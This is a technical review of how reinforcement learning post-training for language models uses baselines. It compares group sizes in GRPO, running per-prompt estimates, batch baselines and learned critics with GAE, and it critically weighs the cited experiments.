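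The formula holds the number of responses per update constant, so experiments that vary this number can seem to contradict it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses on models with 7 billion parameters, with larger groups using more computation per update. The largest groups learned most from a given number of prompts. For a given amount of total computation, small groups did better when that amount was low and large groups did better when it was high.

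*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of eight generally beat groups of 16 to 128 in classical reinforcement learning environments. However, its groups came from parallel environments that soon reached different states, so the rewards in a group may have differed for reasons unrelated to the policy.

Larger groups help partly because their rewards are less often all equal. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) trains robot policies and grades the quality of their runs, so that a group in which every run succeeds, or every run fails, still produces an update. With the total fixed at 512 runs per update, the improvement over the ordinary method was largest with groups of eight, smaller with groups of 16 and almost zero with groups of 32, where fewer groups had equal outcomes.

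Using a single group size for all prompts is a compromise. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that eight responses can be more than an easy question needs but too few to include a correct answer to a hard one. Gong and colleagues also name prompt-specific group sizes as a next step.

### Groups of two

The smallest possible group has two responses. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with groups of two kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of GRPO with groups of 16, while using 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time.

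With two responses per prompt, GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1 if one response is right and the other wrong, and zero to both otherwise. RLOO gives the same numbers, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer shifts weight between easy and hard prompts. At least half of all pairs produce no update, and at a success rate of 10 per cent the share is 82 per cent.

Wu and colleagues conclude that GRPO works because it contrasts good responses with bad ones, and that an accurate baseline matters little. They compare it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, usually collected in advance, by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Let $g^+$ be the direction of parameter change that makes a correct response more likely, $g^-$ the same for a wrong one, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. Subtracting a suitably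 scaled $g^-$ from $g^+$ leaves a variance of

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(g^+)$$

Wu and colleagues argue that the correlation is substantial because the same model wrote both responses to the same prompt.

This explanation is doubtful. The result requires a positive covariance, but GRPO samples responses independently, so for any one prompt, the covariance between the direction of a randomly drawn correct response and that of a randomly drawn wrong one is zero. Differences between prompts don't obviously help either. The average direction over all responses to a prompt is zero, so the average for correct responses points the opposite way from the average for wrong ones. The standard account can explain why pairs work, since two independent responses give an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the policy gradient.

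The experimental result does not depend on the explanation, but the 98.1 per cent is a share of final performance, not of the improvement from training. If training with groups of 16 raised a score from 40 to 50, training with pairs would reach 98.1 per cent of that final score, or about 49, and lose nearly a tenth of the gain. That would still be a good result with an eighth of the responses. The experimental result is also compatible with the large errors for $K=2$ in the table, because training takes many small steps and some of the noise in individual updates averages out.

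### A running estimate for each prompt

A baseline can also come from earlier attempts at the same prompt. In Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), Xu and Ding sample one response per prompt and keep a running estimate $\hat v$ of each prompt's success rate. They store a discounted count of successes, $\alpha$, and one of failures, $\beta$. After a response with reward $r$, the algorithm updates them:

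$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is a forgetting factor between 0.875 and 0.96. It is lower when the policy has changed a lot since its last attempt at the prompt, so that outdated results lose weight faster.

Suppose the counts are 2.4 successes and 5.6 failures, so the estimate is 0.30. A correct response then has an advantage of 0.70. With $\rho = 0.875$, the new counts are 3.1 and 4.9, and the estimate for the next attempt is 0.39. The advantage uses the old estimate, which does not depend on the new response, so the baseline is valid.

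If the policy did not change, an estimate with $\rho = 0.875$ would eventually be as accurate as an average of 15 responses, which is the baseline that a group of 16 provides. With $\rho = 0.96$ it would match an average of 49. But the policy does change, so the estimate lags and partly reflects earlier versions of it. The method also needs a starting value and training that returns to the same prompts. Xu and Ding sample eight responses per prompt before training to get the starting values. This takes as much generation as one pass through the data with groups of eight, although later runs with the same model and data can reuse the results.

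In a comparison of SPO and GRPO, Qwen3-8B learned to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each training step used 2,048 prompts for SPO, and 256 prompts with groups of eight for GRPO. On five competition benchmarks, the average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 48.1 per cent before training to 56.0 with SPO and 55.7 with GRPO. With a majority vote over 32 attempts, SPO scored 63.8 per cent and GRPO 60.4. SPO also normalises advantages over the whole batch and samples prompts more often when their estimated success rate is near one half, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

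Smaller runs tested individual components on one benchmark, AIME 25. Accuracy fell sharply without the running estimate. Without the eight initial responses, training was unstable at first and ended at a lower accuracy. A baseline calculated before training and never updated also did worse than the running estimate. These results support a baseline that, like a group average, is specific to the prompt and reasonably up to date.

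Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Moving Frontier*, extended the idea to agents that shop on a simulated website or carry out household tasks in a text-based environment. Their method also generates one run per task and starts its running estimate without any initial samples. They report that it matched or beat group methods while using much less compute for generation. The method also stores recent runs to judge individual steps, so the running estimate alone doesn't explain the results. A critic is another way to train on one response per prompt.

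### One baseline for the whole batch

The simplest alternative is to subtract the same number from every reward in the batch. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The batch typically has 1,024 responses or more, so a single response hardly affects either statistic and the bias is negligible. The division scales all advantages in the batch by the same factor, so unlike GRPO's, it does not favour particular prompts.

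A batch average ignores how difficult each prompt is. If the policy solves half the prompts 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, the baseline is 0.5 for every prompt. A correct answer to an easy prompt then has an advantage of +0.5, although it is only 0.1 better than expected. The mean squared advantage is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for exact prompt-specific baselines.

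Despite this, the method worked well on open-ended chat, where no checker exists. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences. On Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, both with groups of four. GRPO and RLOO are very similar methods, so the 2.2-point gap between them suggests that smaller differences in this experiment are not meaningful. The near-tie between REINFORCE++ and GRPO still counts against the idea that open-ended tasks need a group, because REINFORCE++ did not compare responses to the same prompt.

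Xu and Ding's test without the running estimate suggests the opposite. Removing the estimate left essentially REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt, which performed badly. The most likely reason is the task. Success rates on competition mathematics problems range from near zero to near one, and subtracting a batch average leaves all that variation between prompts in the advantages. A reward model's scores for chat responses may vary less between prompts, relative to how much they vary within a prompt, although Hu and colleagues did not measure this.

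For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues return to using groups. They subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters that used Python to solve mathematics problems, this version averaged 24.1 per cent on competition benchmarks, compared with 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. It also estimated the KL penalty differently from GRPO, which may account for part of its lead over GRPO.

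Hu and colleagues argue that training a policy to outscore other responses in its group leads to overfitting. They trained on only 30 competition problems from 2024 and tested on the 2025 edition. GRPO reached 95 per cent on the training problems and zero on the new ones, while REINFORCE++ with several responses per prompt reached 71 per cent on the training problems and 2.5 per cent on the new ones. With 16 attempts per problem, the REINFORCE++ model solved 40 per cent of the new problems and the GRPO model almost none. A normal training set is far larger than 30 problems, so the test shows how GRPO behaves under extreme repetition but is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

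### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that group baselines are systematically too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. Their argument concerns mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong response. In a mixed group of eight, at least one response is correct, so the average reward is at least 0.125 even if the policy's true success rate on the prompt is 0.01. Similarly, every mixed group includes a wrong response, which makes the average too low on easy prompts.

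For a success rate $p$, the average reward in mixed groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar R \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^K}{1 - p^K - (1-p)^K}$$

At $p = 0.1$ and $K = 8$ this is about 0.18. Yang and colleagues infer that correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong responses to easy prompts get too little blame, so the policy learns too little from hard prompts.

The bias disappears when all groups are counted. At $p = 0.1$, 57 per cent of groups are mixed, with an average reward of 0.18, and nearly all the rest contain only wrong answers. The overall average is therefore 0.57 × 0.18, or about 0.1, which is the true success rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only mixed groups and does not show that the baseline is biased over all groups, so the paper's title overstates the result.

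The advantages of individual responses are also right on average, apart from a constant factor. With the group mean as the baseline, a correct response at $p = 0.1$ has an average advantage of 0.79 instead of the ideal 0.9, because including the response's own reward in the mean scales the advantage by 7/8. The leave-one-out baseline removes this factor. Under leave-one-out, wrong responses in mixed groups average −0.19, nearly twice the ideal −0.1. But only 52 per cent of wrong responses are in mixed groups, and the rest have an advantage of zero, so the average over all wrong responses is −0.1. The bias therefore appears only when the average excludes equal-reward groups.

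Some algorithms leave out groups in which every response gets the same reward. Sampling groups for a prompt until one has mixed rewards divides the prompt's average update by the probability of a mixed group. This makes the update 1.76 times as large at a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and barely changes it at $p = 0.5$. With a leave-one-out baseline, the direction of the average update stays the same. The hard prompt therefore gains weight, which is the opposite of the neglect that Yang and colleagues describe.

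The theorem also extends to graded rewards, but the bias still depends on dropping groups whose rewards are too similar. With a judge's finely graded scores, an algorithm that drops only groups with identical rewards would drop almost none, and the bias would be negligible.

Their proposed correction, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), tracks the model's overall success rate $C$ across recent batches and compares each group's average with it. It then multiplies each advantage by

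$$\lambda\, e^{\pm|\bar R - C|}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct responses to prompts that are harder than average and for wrong responses to easier ones, and negative otherwise. For example, if one of eight responses is correct and $C$ is 0.5, the correct response's advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.27 and each wrong response's shrinks from −0.125 to −0.086, leaving $\lambda$ aside.

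HA-DW raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base under GRPO, from 49.6 to 52.5 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a small Llama model. Scores on two programming benchmarks rose by about 2.5 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the tracked success rate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8 to 48.1 per cent, so most of the gain did not require tracking the success rate.

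These gains do not show that the original baseline was biased, because HA-DW changes the objective. It weights a response according to its own reward, so the policy is rewarded more for rare successes on hard prompts and punished more for rare failures on easy ones. This change may well help even if the baseline was unbiased, and the results fit that explanation. On MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 3.4 points on the hardest problems and performed about the same on the others.

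## How does a critic work, and why did many training recipes drop it?

A critic predicts the final reward from each partial response, so it can supply a baseline even when the algorithm samples only one response per prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues describe the critic as typically a copy of the language model with a value head, an output layer that produces a single number instead of next-token probabilities. PPO trains this copy alongside the policy.

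Training with a critic was the standard way to learn from human preferences in the early 2020s. In 2024 and 2025, many developers switched to group baselines because critics take a lot of compute and memory, and because a default setting carried over from work on video games and simulated robotics made them fail on long responses.

### From predictions to advantages

Let $s_t$ stand for the prompt and all the tokens before token $t$. The critic, with parameters $\phi$, estimates the average reward of responses that begin this way:

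$$V_\phi(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$$

The simplest training target is the reward that the response went on to earn. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts $\phi$ to reduce

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

The error is smallest when each prediction equals the average reward of responses with that beginning.

Subtracting the prediction from the final reward gives the advantage $R - V(s_t)$. This is correct on average but noisy, because everything the policy writes after token $t$ also affects $R$. The alternative is to measure how much the prediction changes when the policy adds token $t$. This change is the temporal-difference residual,

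$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$. If the only reward comes at the end, $r_t$ is zero before the last token and equals $R$ there, and the value after the last token is zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the residuals with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

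When $\lambda = 0$, the sum includes only the immediate change in the prediction. When $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum is $R - V(s_t)$. The full formula also has a discount factor, which language model training normally sets to 1.

Suppose a response to a mathematics problem has three steps, each treated as one token. The critic predicts a 30 per cent chance of success at the start, 60 per cent after a useful substitution and 10 per cent after a sign error. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is zero.

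| Method | Substitution | Sign error | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0.5$ | +0.03 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0.95$ | −0.27 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Group average of 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With a critic, the sign error gets the most negative advantage at any $\lambda$, whereas with a group average all three steps get the same negative advantage. At $\lambda = 1$ the substitution also gets a negative advantage, but only because this response failed. If 60 per cent of responses that make the substitution succeed, its average advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.3, the same as at $\lambda = 0$.

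If the critic's predictions are accurate, a low $\lambda$ can therefore reduce the number of samples needed to assign credit correctly. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise to the update but don't bias it. At lower values the advantage also includes the critic's predictions from after token $t$. Those predictions depend on the token, so their errors can bias the update.

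PPO puts these advantages into the clipped objective that GRPO later adopted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) takes the minimum of a clipped and an unclipped term, which makes the objective a pessimistic estimate of the improvement.

### The reward signal fades with length

Rearranging the GAE sum shows how much of an advantage comes from the observed reward:

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

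The first two terms form a weighted average of the final reward and the critic's later predictions. The weight on the final reward is $\lambda^{T-t}$, which shrinks exponentially with distance from the end.

| Tokens before the end | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.37 |
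| 10,000 | $2 \times 10^{-223}$ | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of about 5 in $10^{23}$ in the advantage of a token 1,000 tokens earlier. Roughly 95 per cent of the weight falls on the critic's predictions for the next 60 tokens. An early token's advantage therefore mostly measures how the critic's prediction changes over the next few dozen tokens, and whether the answer was right has little effect on the calculation.

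An accurate critic would still give useful advantages, since its predictions would already reflect the likely outcome. But many PPO implementations also use GAE to train the critic, with $A_t + V(s_t)$ as the target. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this trains the critic's early predictions towards its own slightly later ones instead of towards the reward. If the critic stored each prediction separately, information about the outcome would travel back only a few dozen tokens per update. A neural network generalises between positions, which speeds this up, but the policy keeps changing while the critic learns.

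Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the choice of 0.95 to Atari games and simulated robotics, where rewards accumulate throughout a run and their total varies a great deal. By contrast, a language model response usually receives a single reward at the end.

### RLOO against PPO on summaries and dialogue

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether training on human preferences needed PPO, at a time when long reasoning responses were still uncommon. They used two unverifiable tasks, summarisation and dialogue with a helpful and harmless assistant. For each task, they trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. They trained Pythia-6.9B on both tasks and Llama-7B on dialogue, and every algorithm used the same reward model for a given combination of model and task. On 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the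 trained models' responses with reference summaries or with the replies that people had preferred.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
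| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The figures are win rates against the references. RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points.

However, "vanilla policy gradient" in this experiment also has a learned critic. It sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops PPO's clipping. It beat PPO in all three settings, by 20.3 points with Llama. Clipping probably explains little of the gap, because it affected less than 5 per cent of the loss terms and removing it slightly improved the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues also ran PPO on the Llama dialogue task with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and each increase raised the reward. The evidence is therefore mainly against bootstrapping, which uses the critic's later predictions in place of the final reward.

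The critic was not much use as a baseline either. REINFORCE, using a single moving average of past rewards as the baseline for all prompts, did slightly better in every setting than vanilla policy gradient, which used the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that preference training has little variance to remove because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. They consider it simpler to treat the whole response as one action and not estimate the value of partial responses.

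With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline by 6 to 9 points. This lead may come from a better baseline or from the extra responses, since REINFORCE sampled only one per prompt. RLOO's success on these tasks is not evidence for side-by-side judging, because the reward model scored each response separately.

PPO's very low score with Llama also suggests a failed run. Its dialogue replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO with four responses. GPT-4 was the only judge of quality, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not check its judgments against human evaluations.

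### DeepSeek-R1's case for GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models with GRPO, and their success did much to spread critic-free training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, learned from groups of 16 responses and improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

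The paper's supplement gives several reasons for avoiding PPO. The critic adds computation to training, and it must predict the final reward from an unfinished response. This is especially hard when the model reasons at length, because it may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. PPO also subtracts a KL penalty at every token, and these penalties add up over the response, which may discourage long answers.

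A critic can do as well as a group baseline even when outcomes are hard to predict. If an early draft reveals little about the outcome, the best prediction stays close to the prompt's overall success rate, which a group average also estimates. A critic that learned to predict this rate would be no worse than a group baseline, though training it would take a lot of compute.

The supplement also compares the two algorithms on MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, which the supplement calls the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to GRPO at $\lambda = 1$.

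This comparison supports a practical argument for GRPO, which performed slightly better without a second model or a search for the right $\lambda$. It doesn't show that critics are inherently worse, since adjusting $\lambda$ alone removed most of PPO's deficit. The comparison also covers only one fairly small model on one task, and the supplement reports no other adjustments to PPO, so it left open whether a better-trained critic could beat a group average.

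### Why PPO collapsed on long responses

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance investigated what goes wrong when PPO trains a model to reason at length. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under standard PPO, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell. The reward did not favor short answers, so they examined the advantages and found that these were too high for tokens near the beginning of a response.

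Yuan and colleagues traced this bias to how the critic is initialised. Developers often initialise it from a reward model, because both produce a single score. But a reward model is trained to score complete responses and tends to give an unfinished response a low score. As the response grows, the score rises even if the reasoning isn't improving. The temporal-difference residuals are therefore positive on average, and GAE adds up more of them for early tokens than for late ones. They argue that the resulting preference for early tokens causes the policy to stop sooner.

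Their remedy is to train the critic before the policy. They freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic on the observed final rewards. The critic's error first falls quickly as its predictions move into the right range, then slowly as it learns which partial responses are promising. The slow phase matters too, since after 100 steps of policy training, the model scored 20.6 per cent on AIME with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1 per cent with 100. The score fell to 25.1 per cent with 150 steps, which Yuan and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting.

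To address the other problem, the fading reward, Yuan and colleagues propose using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's training targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. They reason that noise does less damage to the critic than to policy updates, because the critic fits an average by regression. With a critic trained this way, the policy can use $\lambda = 0.95$ even on a long response, because the critic's predictions a few dozen tokens ahead already contain information about the outcome.

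With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the combined method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), scored 41.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 35.8 per cent for GRPO and 5.6 per cent for standard PPO. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent and GRPO 38.9. The two methods were nearly equal in other subjects. VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent and GRPO 49.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and they scored 12.8 and 12.6 per cent, respectively, on programming contests.

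The policy did best with a $\lambda$ slightly below 1. With the critic's own $\lambda$ fixed at 1, AIME scores were 34.3 per cent at a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. This reverses the ranking in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues and by DeepSeek. Critic quality is a plausible explanation, because bootstrapping replaces noise with the critic's errors, which helps only when those errors are small.

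Yuan and colleagues also report a run without separate $\lambda$ values for the policy and critic, which scored 29.4 per cent. Its results match those of the run with a policy $\lambda$ of 1 on three of four measures, so it probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both models. If so, it shows the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy but not how much fading rewards harm the critic.

### VAPO and a lambda that depends on length

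A follow-up from ByteDance tests that directly. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, keep the critic's preparation and its $\lambda$ of 1, but let the policy's $\lambda$ vary with the length $T$ of the response. The GAE weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, a rough measure of how many tokens ahead an advantage looks. Setting this sum equal to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response gives

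$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha T, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

With their choice of $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000.

This rule keeps the balance between observed reward and prediction the same at every length, but it gives the final reward almost no weight at the beginning of a response. At the first token, the weight is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which for $\alpha = 0.05$ is $e^{-20}$, or 2 in a billion. The weight exceeds 0.37 only in roughly the last twentieth of the response. Earlier tokens still depend on the critic, so its training matters a great deal. A newer recipe, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), sets $\alpha$ to 0.4, which raises the weight at the first token to about 0.08.

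VAPO scored 60.4 per cent on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B. Group methods using the same base model had published scores of 47 per cent for DeepSeek's GRPO run and 50 per cent for DAPO. VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60 per cent as many steps, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61 per cent. Yue and colleagues then removed their seven changes to PPO one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
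| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without training the critic first | 11% |
| Without separate $\lambda$ values | 33% |
| Without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53% |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55% |
| Standard PPO | 5% |

The first three changes concern the critic, and removing two of them lowered the score the most. Yue and colleagues attribute the low score of the run without separate values to the decay of the reward signal, which supports the diagnosis of fading rewards.

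The comparison with DAPO is a less clear test of critics against groups. VAPO uses DAPO's higher clipping limit and equal token weights, but adds a term that directly imitates correct responses. Without that term, VAPO scored 54 per cent, only four points more than DAPO. The scores for the group-based methods also came from earlier reports instead of new runs by the same team.

VAPO samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, although its baseline comes from the critic. Sampling one response to each of 8,192 prompts instead lowered the score by five points to 55 per cent, which was still higher than DAPO's. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of a richer contrast between good and bad responses. If the gap is real, repeated sampling has a benefit separate from the group average, but the evidence is a single comparison.

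Other critic-based work from the period showed no such lead. *VAPO* mentions Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO with the observed reward instead of bootstrapping and performed about as well as the group methods.

### Evidence against setting lambda to 1

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the bias from bootstrapping, but training was unstable at that setting in some experiments. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, yet at $\lambda = 1$ the critic's training targets began to grow exponentially after about 100 steps. On four problems the model could sometimes solve, training at $\lambda = 1$ shortened the responses, but it took far more steps than a similar run at 0.95 on eight problems.

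Fatemi and colleagues explain this with a bound on accumulated error. If each temporal-difference residual before the last token is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, together they can shift the average advantage by up to about $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$ when $\lambda < 1$, but by up to $\varepsilon T/2$ when $\lambda = 1$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a response of 10,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.02 when $\lambda = 0.95$ and 5 when $\lambda = 1$.

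The critic could approach the bound at $\lambda = 1$ only by making enormous predictions. The residuals cancel, leaving $R - V(s_t)$, so if every prediction lies between −1 and 1, no prediction error can exceed 2. The cancellation also makes the critic's target equal to the final reward. A constant reward of −0.5 should therefore give a constant target, so Fatemi and colleagues' explanation for the growing targets does not work. An additional per-token penalty or an implementation problem could have caused the growth.

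The instability may also come from PPO's clipping. Qi and colleagues saw PPO collapse at $\lambda = 1$ when training on 1,460 solvable problems, but training was stable at the same $\lambda$ with a different clipping rule. Yuan and colleagues' results better support using a policy $\lambda$ slightly below 1, because they come from a larger model, a normal training set, and a critic that had learned to predict the reward before policy training began.

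### Memory, computation and tuning

Even a good critic takes up a lot of memory. In a common training setup, each trainable parameter needs about 16 bytes for its value, gradient and optimiser state. A critic with 32 billion parameters therefore adds about 512 gigabytes, which would not fit on six 80-gigabyte GPUs. Processing long responses takes additional memory. Venkatraman and colleagues also mention the engineering work of maintaining a separate value model.

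The extra computation is proportionally smaller. The critic must process every response and update its parameters, but it doesn't generate text, which is usually the slowest part of training. VAPO trains its critic for 50 steps before updating the policy, and VC-PPO does so for 100. The policy still has to generate responses during these steps. VinePPO avoids a critic by sampling new continuations from partial responses, but this requires much more generation.

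Tuning the critic may have been the greater obstacle. A developer has to choose its starting point, how long to train it in advance, its learning rate and one or two values of $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues set the critic's learning rate at twice the policy's, Qi and colleagues at ten times and Fatemi and colleagues at 18 times. A poor choice can ruin a run, as in the one that skipped advance training and scored 11 per cent. A group average has no parameters to train and little to tune apart from the group size.

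## Can a group baseline say which part of a response deserves credit?

A group baseline cannot show which part of a single response deserves credit, because every token in the response gets the same advantage. Training makes a good step in a failed response less likely along with the mistake that spoiled the answer, and only averaging over many responses separates the two.

Suppose a policy solves a problem 25 per cent of the time. In one response, a good step raises the chance of success to 80 per cent, a later mistake lowers it to 10 per cent, and the final answer is wrong, for a reward of 0. The table compares a group whose average reward is 0.25 with a critic whose predictions are exactly right, using generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.

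| Method | Good idea | Slip | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.25 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.55 | −0.70 | −0.10 |

At $\lambda = 1$, even a perfect critic gives the good idea an advantage of −0.25, the same as the group average does. At $\lambda = 0$, the perfect critic gives it +0.55, even though the response failed.

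Over many samples, the group baseline gives the same credit as the critic. Of the responses that contain the idea, 80 per cent succeed with an advantage of +0.75 and 20 per cent fail with −0.25, which averages +0.55. The slip averages 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15. Training changes the slip's probability only relative to other ways of continuing from the good idea, which average +0.55. The difference is −0.70, which matches the critic's figure. A language model rarely writes the same long passage twice, so most of this averaging happens through shared parameters, across similar steps in different responses.

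At $\lambda = 1$, the benefit of a critic is lower noise. Under Lehmann's approximation, the noise at a token depends on the mean square of its advantage. Just after the good idea, this mean square is 0.16 with the exact critic and 0.16 + 0.55² = 0.46 with the group average. After the slip, the two values are nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.11.

Crediting the good idea within this one response therefore requires bootstrapping from an accurate critic. If the critic predicted 0.2 after the idea instead of 0.8, the idea would get an advantage of −0.05 at $\lambda = 0$.

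Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, correctly point out that the group average estimates the expected reward only at the prompt and is a biased estimate at later positions, but an inaccurate baseline does not bias the policy update. Their method weights tokens by position, using powers of $\lambda$ and no critic. It raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by more than 3 points over GRPO. However, every token in a response still gets an advantage of the same sign, so a good step is still penalized for a mistake elsewhere in the response. Leaving clipping aside, one variant gives less weight to the end of a response and another to the beginning. Both improved on GRPO, so the gain probably did not come from identifying good steps.

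### Responses that begin the same way

A group carries some information about steps when several of its responses start with the same tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO is then equivalent to an algorithm with step-level rewards, where each token's reward is the average final reward of all responses in the group that share the text up to and including that token. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally.

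The group update can be written as a sum over pairs of responses. Each pair contributes $(R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$, where $s_i$ is the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. If two responses share an opening, its terms are identical in $s_i$ and $s_j$ and cancel, so the pair affects only the tokens after the responses diverge.

In a group of six responses, three might open with the good idea, word for word. If two of those three succeed and the other four responses in the group fail, the average reward is 0.33 for the group and 0.67 for the responses that share the opening. The combined update then makes the idea more likely, even though one of the three responses later made a mistake. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the opposite case. Three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 share an opening, and the other three each have a reward of 0.5. The opening's average of 0.33 is below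 the group's average of 0.42, so the update makes the opening less likely, even though the best response began with it.

The theorem regroups terms already in GRPO's loss, so it adds no new information. It describes the same averaging as before, within one group. How much this averaging helps depends on how much text the responses share.

Sullivan and Koller looked for shared openings while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had one, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. But a single common first token counts as a shared opening, and responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long. A better measure is the proportion of each response that lies within a shared opening, which rose sharply as accuracy levelled off. By that stage the responses have become more alike, which also leaves fewer alternatives to compare. The model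 was small, and its sampling temperature of 0.75 favours likely tokens, which makes shared openings more common.

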